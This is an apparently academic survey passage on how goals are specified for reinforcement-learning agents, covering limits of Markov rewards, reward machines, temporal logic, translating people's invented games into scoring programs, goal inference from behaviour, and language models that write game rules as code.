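They proved that each form includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One of their examples has only two states and two actions. It can be pictured as a robot that goes back and forth between a left room and a right room and switches on either a red or a green light each time it enters one. The owner wants the two rooms to have different colours and doesn't mind which room gets which. The state records only which room the robot is in.

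Let the robot start on the left. Its value is then a sum of two parts, one for the colour it uses on the left and one for the colour it uses on the right. Call the left part x_red or x_green and the right part y_red or y_green. The two acceptable policies have the values

x_red + y_green and x_green + y_red,

and the two unacceptable ones have the values

x_red + y_red and x_green + y_green.

The scores of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as the scores of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than both of the others, whatever rewards the owner chooses. A reward for red on the left raises the score of the robot that uses red everywhere as much as that of the robot that alternates.

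The same difficulty arises in larger tasks. Abel and colleagues mention a grid in which an agent may move in any direction, as long as it always moves in the same one. DeepMind (2021), where several of the researchers worked, gave the example of a robot that may circle an obstacle either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and a Markov reward cannot depend on that.

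Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random tasks at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, confirm that a Markov reward can make any single fixed policy optimal, provided the policy depends only on the state and involves no randomness. The owner could therefore choose one arrangement to reward, such as red on the left and green on the right. But the robot would then lose points for the opposite arrangement, which the owner likes equally well. Skalse and Abate also argue that learning programs rarely find the best policy in complex environments, so a reward must rank imperfect policies correctly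 as well. This seems right for robots but less important for small games that a computer can solve completely.

Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that determines whether a suitable reward exists and returns one if so. A policy's value is the sum of each state's reward weighted by how often the policy visits that state, with later visits discounted. Requiring acceptable policies to score higher than others therefore produces a set of linear inequalities, which standard software can solve.

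One test of the algorithm used a well-known grid world with a goal square and a fire square, where the agent sometimes slips sideways. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. A program that learned from the algorithm's reward soon found one of these policies, but a program that learned from the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, settled on slightly different behaviour. For an author who wanted that much caution, the usual reward contains a specification error, even though it looks like a natural way to write the task.

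### Reward machines

If a reward needs to depend on the past, the author can give it a memory. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a finite set of machine states U, a starting state u₀, and two functions. One function computes the next machine state from the current one and the latest step in the environment:

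u_{t+1} = δ_U(u_t, s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

The other assigns a reward function to each change of machine state, so the same action can earn a point at one time and nothing at another.

Take the instruction "touch A before B". A machine for it needs four states, which we can call Start, Ready, Finished and Failed.

| Machine state | Agent touches only A | Agent touches only B | Agent touches both at once |
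|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Go to Ready | Go to Failed | Go to Failed |
| Ready | Stay | Go to Finished, reward 1 | Go to Finished, reward 1 |

The state doesn't change when the agent touches nothing, and it never changes after reaching Finished or Failed. A Markov reward based only on the agent's position would be the same for touching B whether or not the agent had been to A. Here, touching B earns a point only from the Ready state.

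The instruction "touch A before B" leaves two cases open, and the author had to decide both. An agent that touches A but never touches B gets no point, although someone giving that instruction might have meant only that B must not come first. Touching both at once from Start counts as a failure, though another author might allow it.

The agent also needs access to the machine state. When the agent is halfway along a corridor between A and B, the right direction depends on whether it has already touched A. Researchers therefore let the learning program treat the pair (s, u) as the state, which makes the reward Markov again. The goal programs of Davidson and colleagues borrow from reward machines, and their interpreter, which tracks its position in the program while the ball is in flight, serves much the same purpose as the machine state.

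A finite machine can count only up to a limit fixed in advance. To end a game after ten throws, it needs a state for each number of throws from zero to ten. No finite machine can check the instruction "touch A any number of times, then touch B the same number of times, then ring the bell". A machine with n states must reach the same state after two different numbers of touches of A, because there are more possible numbers than states. It can't distinguish those two cases afterwards, so it will either accept a wrong number of touches of B or reject a correct one.

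The total score can still grow without limit. A machine can give a point for every touch of A and take one away for every touch of B, so the undiscounted return is the difference between the two counts. But the machine can't make the reward for the bell depend on that difference.

### Objectives in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) lets an author state a condition on the whole run without designing a machine. It adds operators for "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. "Touch A before B" becomes

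(¬B U A) ∧ ◇B,

where ¬ means "not", U means "until", ∧ means "and", and ◇ means "eventually". The agent must not touch B until it touches A, and it must touch B at some point. This formula differs from the machine above in one case. If the agent touches both at once from the start, the formula counts a success and the machine a failure. Two reasonable people could write these two specifications from the same sentence and never notice the difference until an agent with long arms came along.

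A formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) is either true or false of a run, and an LTL objective ranks policies by the probability that the formula is true. This suits requirements such as "always stay out of the water", and LTL is also useful for checking the rules of games. But a formula doesn't distinguish degrees of success, so "eventually touch A" is true whether the agent takes ten steps or ten million.

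LTL objectives can also be very hard to learn. Suppose a robot has to patrol a dock forever and stay out of the water. If its chance of slipping at each step is zero, it satisfies the formula with probability 1, but if the chance is one in 10,000, it will eventually fall in, so the probability is 0. Yet even with that risk, the robot would not slip in about 90 percent of thousand-step trials. In longer trials, a smaller risk could still go undetected. Unless we know in advance how small a nonzero risk can be, no finite amount of experience guarantees a good estimate of the probability that the formula holds.

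Discounted rewards avoid this sudden jump. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 1 for falling in, a slip rate of one in 10,000 lowers the robot's expected return by only about 0.01 compared with a perfectly safe dock. Learning becomes easier, but the objective has changed. A robot that maximises discounted reward will accept a small permanent risk of falling in if the dock offers enough reward, which the original instruction did not allow.

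### Several aims, risk, and what could have happened

Skalse and Abate identify three broad classes of tasks that Markov rewards mostly cannot express. The first is tasks with several objectives. Suppose three policies for a household robot score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for cleaning and keeping quiet. An owner who judges each policy by its lower score prefers the third.

If the two scores are combined with positive weights w₁ and w₂, the balanced policy gets 4w₁ + 4w₂, and the other two get 10w₁ and 10w₂. The larger of those last two is at least 5w₁ + 5w₂, so one of the extreme policies always scores higher than the balanced one. Negative weights would penalise cleaning or quiet. Skalse and Abate prove in general that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if some weighted sum of them gives the same ranking. Apart from degenerate cases, this rules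 out "safety first, then speed" and "as fast as possible, provided that safety reaches a certain level". The result resembles John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about collective choice, in which a group's utility has to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

Risk aversion is also difficult to express. Someone might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists describe such preferences by applying a function that flattens out, such as the square root, to the total. The safe policy then averages about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. But Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward has a return equal to the square root of another reward's return on every possible trajectory, at least for discount factors of 0.5 or more. The only possible changes to the return are rescaling it by a constant and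 adding a constant. The square root fails because a cautious agent's next choice can depend on how much it has already earned, which a Markov reward cannot take into account.

Designers of GDL games don't have this problem, because they can change the value of a draw. Skalse and Abate note the same exception for tree-shaped environments, where the reward at a leaf can be any function of the original total. But writing such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward will not produce the same behaviour in a different environment.

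Their remaining class, and the most unusual, is "modal" tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. Their main example is an instruction never to enter a state from which the agent cannot return to where it started.

Suppose a robot starts in the hall of a house with a cellar. In house 1, the cellar door locks behind anyone who goes down, and in house 2, it opens from both sides. The instruction forbids entering the cellar in house 1 but allows it in house 2. If the author knows the robot will work in house 1, a penalty for entering the cellar is enough, but in house 2 the same penalty keeps the robot out unnecessarily.

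The rule could instead deduct points when the robot enters the cellar and return them when it comes back up. This works for a robot that visits the cellar and returns. But a robot that goes down in house 2 and stays to do the laundry never gets its points back, even though it could leave at any time and so hasn't broken the instruction. A robot that does the same in house 1 has broken the instruction, but its record is identical: hall, cellar, cellar, cellar.

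No score based on the record alone can separate the two cases, whether it comes from a reward machine, an LTL formula or a goal program that reads the whole trajectory. The record lacks the necessary information about the door because neither robot tried it. Skalse and Abate suggest giving the reward another input, the environment's transition function τ, which specifies where each action leads. A modal reward R(s, a, τ) can subtract a point whenever the robot enters a state from which, according to τ, it cannot return.

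They prove that for any one known environment, an ordinary reward can replace a modal one. For example, the reward's designer can work out which states have no way back and penalise those. But if the modal reward really depends on τ, the environment's transition function, no single ordinary reward can replace it in all environments. Abel and colleagues reached a related result without modal tasks. They showed that even when a suitable reward exists for each of several environments, there may be none that suits them all.

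Game rules often contain modal conditions. Checkmate, for example, depends on whether the king could escape. A program can evaluate these conditions because a game's author writes the environment as well as the objective, so the program can work out from the text what is possible, whereas someone who sends a robot into an unfamiliar house has no such description of the house.

### Comparing seventeen ways to state an objective

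Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms for specifying objectives, including Markov rewards, reward machines and linear temporal logic (LTL). They count one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

Reward machines can express every objective that Markov rewards can, since a Markov reward is a reward machine with a single state. Beyond that, the practical formalisms can't be ranked from least to most expressive. The table gives examples of how they differ. "Limit average reward" means the average reward per step over an endless run.

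| Objective | Can express it | Cannot express it |
|---|---|---|
| Never fall in the water, with every fixed risk per step as bad as certain failure | LTL, limit average reward | Markov rewards, reward machines |
| Rank three fully predictable policies as best, middling and worst | Markov rewards, limit average reward | LTL |
| Do the right thing at the first step, whatever happens later | Markov rewards, LTL | Limit average reward |
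| Succeed at least half the time, with no extra credit for more | A function applied to the expected return | Any function that scores single runs and averages the scores |

The last row matters for goal programs, because a program that reads one run and returns a score can't express that objective. It can give a point for each success, but then an agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time scores higher on average than one that succeeds 50 percent of the time. It can't score all success rates above a threshold equally, because a success rate depends on many runs.

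The comparison does not show which formalism is easiest to write or to learn from. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general, but leave the trade-off between expressiveness and tractability to later work. They also consider only policies that depend on the current state, not the agent's history, though many of their results hold more widely.

Some of the equivalences rest on constructions as artificial as those in the universality proofs for games. One proof shows that applying an arbitrary function to the return of a Markov reward can express any scoring of trajectories. It chooses rewards so that every trajectory has a different total, and the function then assigns the desired score to each total. Another proof needs a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which comes to 40,000 rewards in an environment with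 100 states and four actions. No author would write objectives like these, and they would give a learning program little guidance.

### What a larger state can fix

Defenders of Markov rewards can object that many of these limits come from a badly chosen state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) points out that Abel and colleagues' results concern rewards that are Markov in the same state space as the environment. If the robot's state also records the last colour it used, the owner can give a point whenever the new colour is different, and the two-room task becomes easy to express. Reward machines use the same remedy, as does a chess program that stores whether the king has moved.

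In the extreme case, the state can contain the entire history, so any score for a finite run can be given as a reward at the last step, as in a game tree. But with four actions and 20 steps there are about a trillion possible histories, and a learning program would hardly ever reach the same state twice. Abel and colleagues give this problem as one reason for studying Markov rewards.

Another remedy is to use more than one reward. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that several Markov rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, where a policy is acceptable if it reaches a minimum on each reward. In the two rooms, one reward can count red lights and another green lights. If the owner requires a suitable minimum of both, only the two policies that mix the colours pass, and no memory is needed.

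Requirements about how often an agent succeeds over many runs are harder to express with rewards, because remembering more of each run does not turn an average into a threshold. Some theorists would say that such requirements are unreasonable. Bowling and colleagues, among others, have found conditions on preferences under which Markov rewards suffice, if the discount may vary from step to step. These conditions build on von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of rational choice, and a person who wants success at least half the time but is indifferent to anything beyond that violates those axioms. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether the axioms or the objectives should be given up. Contracts often set thresholds, though a customer who demands on-time delivery in 95 percent of cases presumably still prefers 99 percent.

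A larger state doesn't help with the cellar door either, unless it includes facts about the door. The robot would have to know or learn how the door works before going through it, and it is safest to learn this without trying the door. Skalse and Abate mention existing algorithms for some modal tasks, including work on avoiding side effects, and sketch a more general approach.

Even where a larger state would work, someone has to know what to put in it. The owner of the two rooms can add the last colour to the state because the task is small enough that the relevant history is obvious. But the speaker who wanted the ball thrown into the bin had not thought about distance.

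## Translating people's own games into scoring programs

People describing a game often leave out details such as distance, and whoever writes the program has to supply them. Davidson and colleagues did this when they translated 98 games into programs by hand. Volunteers had invented the games in a simulation of a child's bedroom and described them in ordinary English.

### Inventing a game in a simulated bedroom

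The volunteers were adults recruited online. Each explored one of three versions of the bedroom, which had the same layout but different numbers of toys. They could pick up objects and drop, throw or stack them. Once they had an idea for a game, they had to describe how to play and score it, and could add instructions for preparing the room. The game had to be for one player and use only the room and its contents.

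The researchers also asked the volunteers how many points they expected to score, which encouraged them to imagine playing. The volunteers then tried their games and could revise them, so each had at least one chance to notice a problem. The software recorded every state and action, producing 382 trajectories.

In *Creativity, Compositionality, and Common Sense in Human Goal Generation*, an earlier analysis of the same games, Davidson, Gureckis and Lake (2022) found that 80 involved some throwing. Most of the others involved stacking objects or putting them in particular places. In one volunteer's game, the player had to drop blocks next to each other until they formed a path from the rug to the desk.

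The games relied on a lot of unstated knowledge. Several volunteers threw blocks, but none proposed stacking balls, although the software allowed players to try. One person who wanted to throw a large beach ball specified that it should land on the bin, since it was too big to go inside. The games also depended on what was in the room. The emptiest room had the necessary objects for only 36 percent of the games invented in the fullest one.

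### The parts of a game program

The researchers based their language on the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998 and describes problems for planning programs. A planning problem must state which conditions should hold at the end, and it may add preferences about how to get there. For games, the researchers found that how to play was essential but an exact end was optional, and fewer than half of the volunteers specified one. The researchers changed the language whenever a volunteer's game needed something it lacked.

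A program in the resulting language has up to four parts:

- an optional setup, which says how to prepare the room;
- one or more preferences, which describe what the player should do;
- an optional end condition, such as a time limit or a number of throws;
- a scoring rule, which turns the preferences into points.

Each setup condition is either "conserved" (it must stay true during play) or "optional" (it may change). Suppose a volunteer wants the bin on the bed and the balls on the desk. The bin presumably has to stay where it is, but the player can't throw a ball without taking it off the desk. People don't need to be told this, but the translator has to mark each condition. The first throw would break the rules if the balls were marked as conserved, and the player could move the bin closer if it were marked as optional.

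The preferences use the temporal words from the ball and bin example, `then`, `once` and `hold`, and two more. `at-end` tests only the final state, which is enough for many stacking games. `hold-while` requires certain events to happen, in order, during a period. A throw that must bounce off a wall can therefore replace the line about the ball's flight with

```
(hold-while (and (in_motion ball) (not (agent_holds ball)))
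            (touch ball wall))
```

The parts of a `then` sequence must follow each other without gaps, so every moment from the first part to the last has to fit one of them. Davidson and colleagues also show how to write these words in linear temporal logic, but they found their own notation more convenient.

The rule "one point for getting a ball in the bin" could be scored in several ways. Suppose a player throws a red ball into the bin twice and a blue ball once. The player gets three points if every success counts, two if each ball counts once, and one if the program records only whether the player succeeded at all.

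Even a word as simple as "adjacent" can leave a decision to whoever writes the interpreter. The games often require two objects to be adjacent, which, according to a note in the language's documentation, will probably mean that the distance between them is below some threshold. Someone who reads only the game's program won't see what threshold was chosen.

### One throwing game, line by line

One volunteer wrote, "Throw a dodgeball into the bin to score points." Each dodgeball in the bin earned a point, and the scoring instructions added that "you lose 1 point every 5 throws". The volunteer gave no setup and no end. With shorter names and slightly simpler notation, the researchers' translation is:

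```
(preference hit
  (exists (?d - dodgeball ?h - hexagonal_bin)
    (then
      (once (agent_holds ?d))
      (hold (and (in_motion ?d) (not (agent_holds ?d))))
      (once (and (in ?h ?d) (not (in_motion ?d)))))))

(preference attempt
  (exists (?d - dodgeball)
    (then
      (once (agent_holds ?d))
      (hold (and (in_motion ?d) (not (agent_holds ?d))))
      (once (not (in_motion ?d))))))

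(scoring
  (- (count hit) (/ (count attempt) 5)))
```

Names that begin with a question mark are variables, and `exists` means any dodgeball and any hexagonal bin will do. `hit` is the sequence from the ball and bin example. `attempt` is the same except that the ball can come to rest anywhere, so it includes hits and misses. The last two lines count the hits and subtract a fifth of the number of attempts.

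Nearly every line settles something that the volunteer left open.

| The volunteer's description | What the program requires | Another reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Throw" | The ball moves freely after the player lets go | The player must also stand some distance away |
| "into the bin" | The ball comes to rest in the bin | A ball that bounces out again also counts |
| A point for each ball in the bin | Successes count if they don't overlap in time | Two balls in the air at once can both score |
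| "throws" | Any release counts, even an accidental drop | Only deliberate attempts count |
| "every 5 throws" | Each throw costs a fifth of a point | The player loses a whole point after every fifth throw |
| No end stated | The player stops at any time | The player stops after an agreed number of throws |

The researchers did not always translate such phrases the same way. In another game, they left out the requirement that the ball come to rest, so a ball that went into the bin and bounced out still scored.

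The two readings of "every 5 throws" give the same score after exactly five or ten throws, but they can lead to different behaviour. The program deducts 0.2 points per throw, so a player who hits the bin once in ten tries, earning an average of 0.1 points per throw, does best by not playing. If the player instead loses a whole point only after the fifth throw, the best strategy is to throw four times and stop, for an average of 0.4 points. The volunteer probably hadn't thought about either strategy.

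Losing whole points seems closer to the volunteer's words. The language may have influenced the translation, because it has no operation for rounding down and a fraction is much easier to write.

Another volunteer did mention distance: "Throwing w Dogball to the can form 1 meter distance". The program requires the distance between player and bin to equal 1 just before the throw. A human scorekeeper would surely accept a throw from 1.2 metres, and probably one from three metres, since that is harder, but neither counts if the interpreter applies the condition strictly.

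The printed version of this program also misnames a preference in its scoring rule, which counts `throwBallToBin` although the program defines it as `throwBallToBinFromOneMeter`. A reader can easily guess the intended name, and an automatic check can catch this kind of mistake. In the 2025 study, all 98 programs passed a check that their scoring or end conditions mention every preference they define. But checking the program alone cannot establish whether "1 meter" meant exactly one metre or at least one.

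### Checking the programs against people's play

The interpreter can score any recording of play. The researchers had recordings of the volunteers playing their own games, so they could use these to test the translations. If a translation is right, the play of the volunteer who invented the game should usually satisfy it.

Davidson and colleagues ran every volunteer's recordings through all 98 programs. They counted each preference and each setup section as a component, for a total of 249. Of these, 226 were satisfied by at least one volunteer. The researchers judged 11 of the other 23 to be very difficult but possible, and the remaining 12 used rare conditions that the interpreter did not cover. Of the 98 game creators, 86 satisfied at least one component of their own game, and 56 satisfied every component.

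These results rule out some gross errors. If the researchers had often swapped the ball and the bin, or required balls to stay on the desk during a throwing game, far fewer components would have been satisfiable. The researchers also found no type of game or level of complexity where authors were especially likely to fall short.

The results for the 42 authors who did not satisfy their whole program are harder to interpret. They had no financial incentive to play well, and some may have tried and failed. At most 23 of their games contain a component that nobody satisfied. In each of the remaining 19 or more, other volunteers satisfied every component the author missed. The author may have played badly, or the program may have required something the author never intended, and the totals don't show which.

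The successes are not conclusive either, because a program that is too permissive is easier to satisfy. If the translator forgot that a ball had to bounce off a wall, the program would still accept the bounced throws of the game's creator, along with everyone else's ordinary throws. The researchers acknowledge that they may have captured only some of the meaning and have no clear evidence of what they missed.

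The test also doesn't cover scoring rules or end conditions, so the game in which a volunteer took a point away every five throws would pass under either reading. The recordings were not entirely independent evidence either, since Davidson and colleagues reported in 2022 that they had tried to use replays to clarify what volunteers meant.

### Common parts and rare ones

To see how much the games had in common, the researchers removed the names of particular objects and counted the patterns that remained. "The player holds a ball" and "the player holds a block" counted as the same pattern, for example. Of the 126 patterns they found, the five most common made up 47.5 percent of all uses, and exactly half appeared only once.

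The most common pattern, with 62 uses, describes an object that moves while the player isn't holding it. Three of the most common patterns are enough to describe throwing a ball into a bin. But one volunteer asked the player to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. Describing that throw requires two patterns that appear nowhere else.

Reusing common patterns saves a translator a lot of work, but it also spreads mistakes. If the usual description of a throw lets the player drop the ball from directly above the bin, every game that copies it without adding a condition will allow this too. Rare patterns each need their own translation, with no earlier uses to learn from. A fixed library of common parts would therefore cover much of what people said but leave many games incomplete.

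The exact counts depend on the researchers' language as well as the volunteers' ideas. In 2022, Davidson and colleagues found 133 patterns in the same number of games. The overall distribution was the same, with four patterns accounting for 47.9 percent of uses and 56.9 percent of patterns appearing only once.

### Games and goals that did not fit

The researchers did not translate 22 of the games into programs. They excluded eight that broke the rules of the task, six duplicates, six that were unclear or underspecified, and two that were too complex. One of the complex games referred to the software's controls, and the other described several games or levels at once. The unclear and complex games make up eight of the 106 distinct games that met the requirements, or about one in 13.

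The share would surely be higher for everyday goals, because the volunteers knew they had to provide a scoring system and received a $2 bonus if their game met the requirements. Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge that translating by hand can be arbitrary, and say they excluded games that needed too much subjectivity or interpretation. The validation results therefore apply only to games the researchers thought they could translate faithfully.

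The researchers defend the scoring requirement by pointing out that any goal can have a score if the player gets a reward for achieving it. But someone still has to recognise when the player has achieved it. This is easy when the goal is to get a ball in a bin, but when the goal is to have a pleasant conversation, recognising success may be the whole difficulty of scoring it.

Davidson and colleagues expect the approach to extend to games with several players, such as tag, and to practical goals, such as finding the light switch in a rented flat without bumping into anything. Both would need new vocabulary. They are less sure about subjective goals, where two listeners may understand the same sentence differently, and about abstract ones such as "I want to do well in school".

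For both, they suggest translating a goal into a probability distribution over programs, or into a program with random elements. This follows a proposal called Rational Meaning Construction, which uses language models to translate sentences into probabilistic programs. They have not tested the suggestion on their games.

For example, suppose someone asks for throws "from far away", and the listener's distribution gives a 20 percent chance that this means at least one metre, 50 percent that it means at least two, and 30 percent that it means at least three. A throw from two metres then has a 70 percent chance of being far enough. If the player hits the bin 80 percent of the time from two metres and 50 percent of the time from three, a throw from two metres scores 0.56 points on average, compared with 0.5 from three.

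A player who maximises the average score will therefore stay at two metres. If the speaker meant three, though, none of those throws count. The distribution represents the uncertainty correctly, but the player still needs either a rule for how much risk to take or a chance to ask the speaker.

Someone has to list the scoring programs that "I want to do well in school" could mean before assigning probabilities to them. Some might reward grades, others understanding, friendships or a teacher's good opinion. If the list leaves out what the speaker cares about, adjusting the probabilities won't correct the omission.

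### Inferring goals from people's shots

*Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler setting to work in the other direction, from behaviour to goal. Its two-dimensional game resembles *Angry Birds*. The player chooses the power and angle of a shot, and the ball interacts with bins, conveyor belts, magnets and portals. With 100 levels of power and 360 angles, each layout allows only 36,000 shots, so a computer can simulate all of them and determine exactly which ones a program rewards, which would be impossible in the bedroom.

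Each volunteer saw five layouts. For each one, they took at least three practice shots, described a goal, and assigned points to different outcomes. They then recorded at least six attempts and scored these themselves. The researchers told them that goals had to be objectively measurable and reasonably achievable. The researchers excluded 20 of the 107 people who submitted data because those 20 had made no meaningful attempt to follow the instructions. They ended up with 394 goals.

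Asking volunteers for points revealed intentions that were missing from their descriptions. One volunteer wrote, "Elevate the ball over the conveyor and into the bin." The volunteer's points included five for getting over the conveyors without hitting the portal and minus five for hitting it. The description doesn't mention a portal, so a translator working from it alone would have missed that part of the goal.

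A language model drafted the programs, and the researchers checked and corrected them. They could compare a program's score for a shot with the score the game's author had given. This is a better test than the one for the bedroom games because it covers the scoring rule and can expose a program that is too generous. However, the researchers don't report how often the two scores agreed.

After playing, the volunteers tended to rate a goal as harder if a small error in aim would cost many points, though the correlation was weak (r = 0.22). Their ratings before playing showed no such relationship, so they had chosen their conditions and points before they had a good sense of how demanding the goal was. Programs with more preferences offered a wider range of scores (r = 0.50), which suggests that people often added conditions as bonuses or minor objectives.

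To infer goals, the researchers gave a computer several goals from the same layout and the recorded shots of the person who had written one of them. The computer had to pick the right goal. Let g be a goal and D the shots d₁, …, d_M. If every goal is equally likely in advance and the shots are independent, Bayes' theorem gives

P(g | D) ∝ P(d₁ | g) × P(d₂ | g) × … × P(d_M | g).

The method therefore needs the probability of each shot under each goal. The computer first calculates the score of all 36,000 shots and rescales the scores. It then blurs them slightly, so that a near miss gets some credit. If A_g(d) is the result for shot d, the probability is

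P(d | g) = exp(A_g(d)/T) / Σ exp(A_g(d′)/T),

where the sum covers all possible shots d′. The constant T determines how strongly players favour high-scoring shots. The researchers fitted T, along with the amount of blurring, to the volunteers' shots.

They used 354 of the goals, leaving out those with too few attempts or fewer than two attempts that scored. They drew 200 random sets of goals for each number of options from two to eight, and for each version of each layout. The method did better than chance in every case.

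A single shot gave modest information about the goal. On 53 goals that the researchers had not used for fitting, the average negative log-probability of a shot was 9.609, compared with about 10.49 if all 36,000 shots were equally likely. Knowing the goal made a typical shot only about 2.4 times as likely as it would be with random aiming.

Davidson and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. It assumes that people are trying to get the highest score, although someone demonstrating a goal may deliberately show a miss or a low-scoring outcome. It also chooses from a short list that includes the right answer. Without that list, successful attempts often fit several programs. Six good throws from across a room fit a program that requires distance just as well as one that also rewards dropping the ball. To distinguish the two, the demonstrator would have to drop a ball and say that it doesn't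 count.

Later methods try to write the program without choosing from a list of candidates. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers Python programs from a few demonstrations and tests them by modelling how an imperfect planner would pursue them. The programs can include subgoals, a preferred order and numerical limits such as distances. Research on learning reward programs from examples inspired *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026), whose programs instead identify high-level patterns in recordings of physics simulations.

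*GRACE* (2025) has a language model mark the recorded states where the agent reached its goal, then write a Python reward function that is meant to give high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to all others. If the function evaluates only one state at a time, it can't distinguish a ball thrown into the bin from one carried there.

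## Language models that turn written rules into code

In *GRACE*, a language model writes only the reward function. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, a language model writes the whole game (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025). The model reads an English rulebook and produces a Python program, called a code world model, that works out the legal moves, the effect of each move and the result. Someone who can explain a game in English therefore doesn't have to learn GDL or Ludii. But the model makes the many small decisions that Davidson and colleagues made by hand for their volunteers' games, and the person who wrote the rulebook may never look at them.

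### From a rulebook to a working player

The process starts with a rulebook and recordings of five games between players who moved at random. The recordings come from a correct version of the game, whose code the language model doesn't get. The model then writes functions that compute:

- the legal moves in any position;
- the position that follows a move;
- whether the game is over and what each player has earned;
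- the odds of chance events such as dice rolls;
- what each player can see.

A GDL author supplies much the same information with the keywords `legal`, `next`, `terminal`, `goal` and `sees`.

The first draft often contains mistakes, so the software turns every recorded step into tests. Given the recorded position and move, the program must produce the recorded next position, rewards and observations without crashing. The share of tests the program passes is called its transition accuracy. When a test fails, the software sends the error message to the model, which writes a corrected version. The method that worked best keeps several versions and chooses which to repair next, favouring those that pass many tests or have had few repairs. It stops when a version passes every test or after 500 attempts.

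The language model's work is mostly done once it has written the program. Before each move, a planner runs 1,000 simulations in the program using Monte Carlo tree search, the method CadiaPlayer used. If the program is correct, more computing time should bring the play closer to optimal.

For games with hidden cards, the language model must also write a function that proposes a possible history of the deal. Suppose a deck contains only a jack, a queen and a king, and a player holds the king. The opponent must have the jack or the queen, and the planner has to consider both, so the function might propose a history in which the opponent received the queen. To test the function, the software replays the proposed history in the program and checks that the player would have seen the same things as in the recording.

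### Results on ten games

Lehrach and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write programs for ten games, including four they invented so that the model could not have seen code for them. In the five games without hidden information, the programs passed every test and were right on more than 99.9 percent of steps in separate matches, some of which a planner had played. Tic-Tac-Toe took two calls to the model and Backgammon about 17.

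The planner then played against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, and against an identical planner that had the true rules. It did at least as well as Gemini in nine of the ten games. The table combines the matches in which the planner moved first with those in which it moved second.

| Game | Wins against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 200 matches | Wins by forfeit | Wins, losses and draws against the planner with the true rules |
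|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 5 (and 195 draws) | 0 | 0, 0, 200 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 3 | 97, 103, 0 |
| Generalized Tic-Tac-Toe | 182 | 0 | 125, 75, 0 |
| Generalized chess | 200 | 189 | 67, 60, 73 |
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 | 15, 185, 0 |

A player forfeits by failing to give a legal move in time, and the players received no list of legal moves. Every win in Backgammon and nearly every win in generalized chess came from a forfeit. A program that lists the legal moves is clearly useful, but these wins are weak evidence of better strategy. The Connect Four results are much better evidence, since Gemini forfeited only three games and lost all the others through play.

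The last column tests the programs themselves, because the two planners differ mainly in the rules they use. In Backgammon, the planner using these programs lost 185 of 200 matches, even though the programs were right on 99.93 percent of steps in the separate games. This result doesn't fit the paper's description of the two planners as similarly good.

Games with hidden information were harder. In gin rummy, the program still failed about a fifth of its tests after 500 calls to the language model. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that the scoring caused the failures, because players knock, add cards to each other's sets and count the cards left over. The planner using this program forfeited 94 percent of its matches against the planner using the true rules. It beat Gemini 2.5 Pro only because Gemini forfeited at least 99 percent of their matches.

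Hand of War, one of the invented card games, was the only game in which the planner did worse than Gemini. The programs were right on about 98 percent of steps, but in 200 matches against a player that moved at random, the planner won only 66 and lost 119. The remaining errors, either in the rules or in the function that guesses hidden cards, must have come at important moments.

### Which parts of the rules survive

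In *Spec2Game*, Cai, Ma and colleagues (2026) scored translations one requirement at a time. They gave 14 language models detailed specifications for small video games such as Snake, Tetris and Space Invaders. The specifications changed some of the usual rules, so a model couldn't simply reproduce the familiar game. The models produced 3,330 complete programs with graphics and controls.

A language model judged whether each requirement was met, using evidence from running the game and, where necessary, the source code. On a core set of 630 programs, the average scores out of 100 were about 81 for game elements, 46 for rules and mechanisms, and 44 for goals and endings. The models that wrote the programs were much better at creating the snake, the food and the walls than at making them behave as specified or ending the game at the right time. This is a serious weakness for anyone using a program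 to state a goal, because the rules and endings determine what a player will pursue.

Whether a program runs is a poor guide to whether it follows its specification. Of the 630 programs, 387 passed all six tests of whether they ran properly, but 87 of those scored below 60 for following the specification. The running tests checked such things as whether the program opened a window, remained stable for about five seconds and closed normally, all of which a game can do with the wrong rules. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99 for running and 58 for following the specification, while Qwen3.8 Max scored 73 on both.

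A score of 46 for rules doesn't mean that the models left out more than half of them. The score for each component is

C = 100 × max(0, r − p/3),

where r is the share of the requirements that the program meets and p, from 0 to 3, measures how far it adds mechanisms that the specification didn't ask for or that conflict with it. A program that meets 80 percent of the requirements but has a deviation of 1 scores only 47. The low averages may therefore reflect additions as well as omissions. Both are specification errors, though a reader checking a program against a list of requirements is more likely to notice something missing than something extra.

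The scores also include the judge's mistakes. They are for first drafts because, unlike Lehrach and colleagues, the researchers neither ran the programs during writing nor let the models repair them. Repair would probably raise the scores, provided the tests covered the rules that were coded incorrectly.

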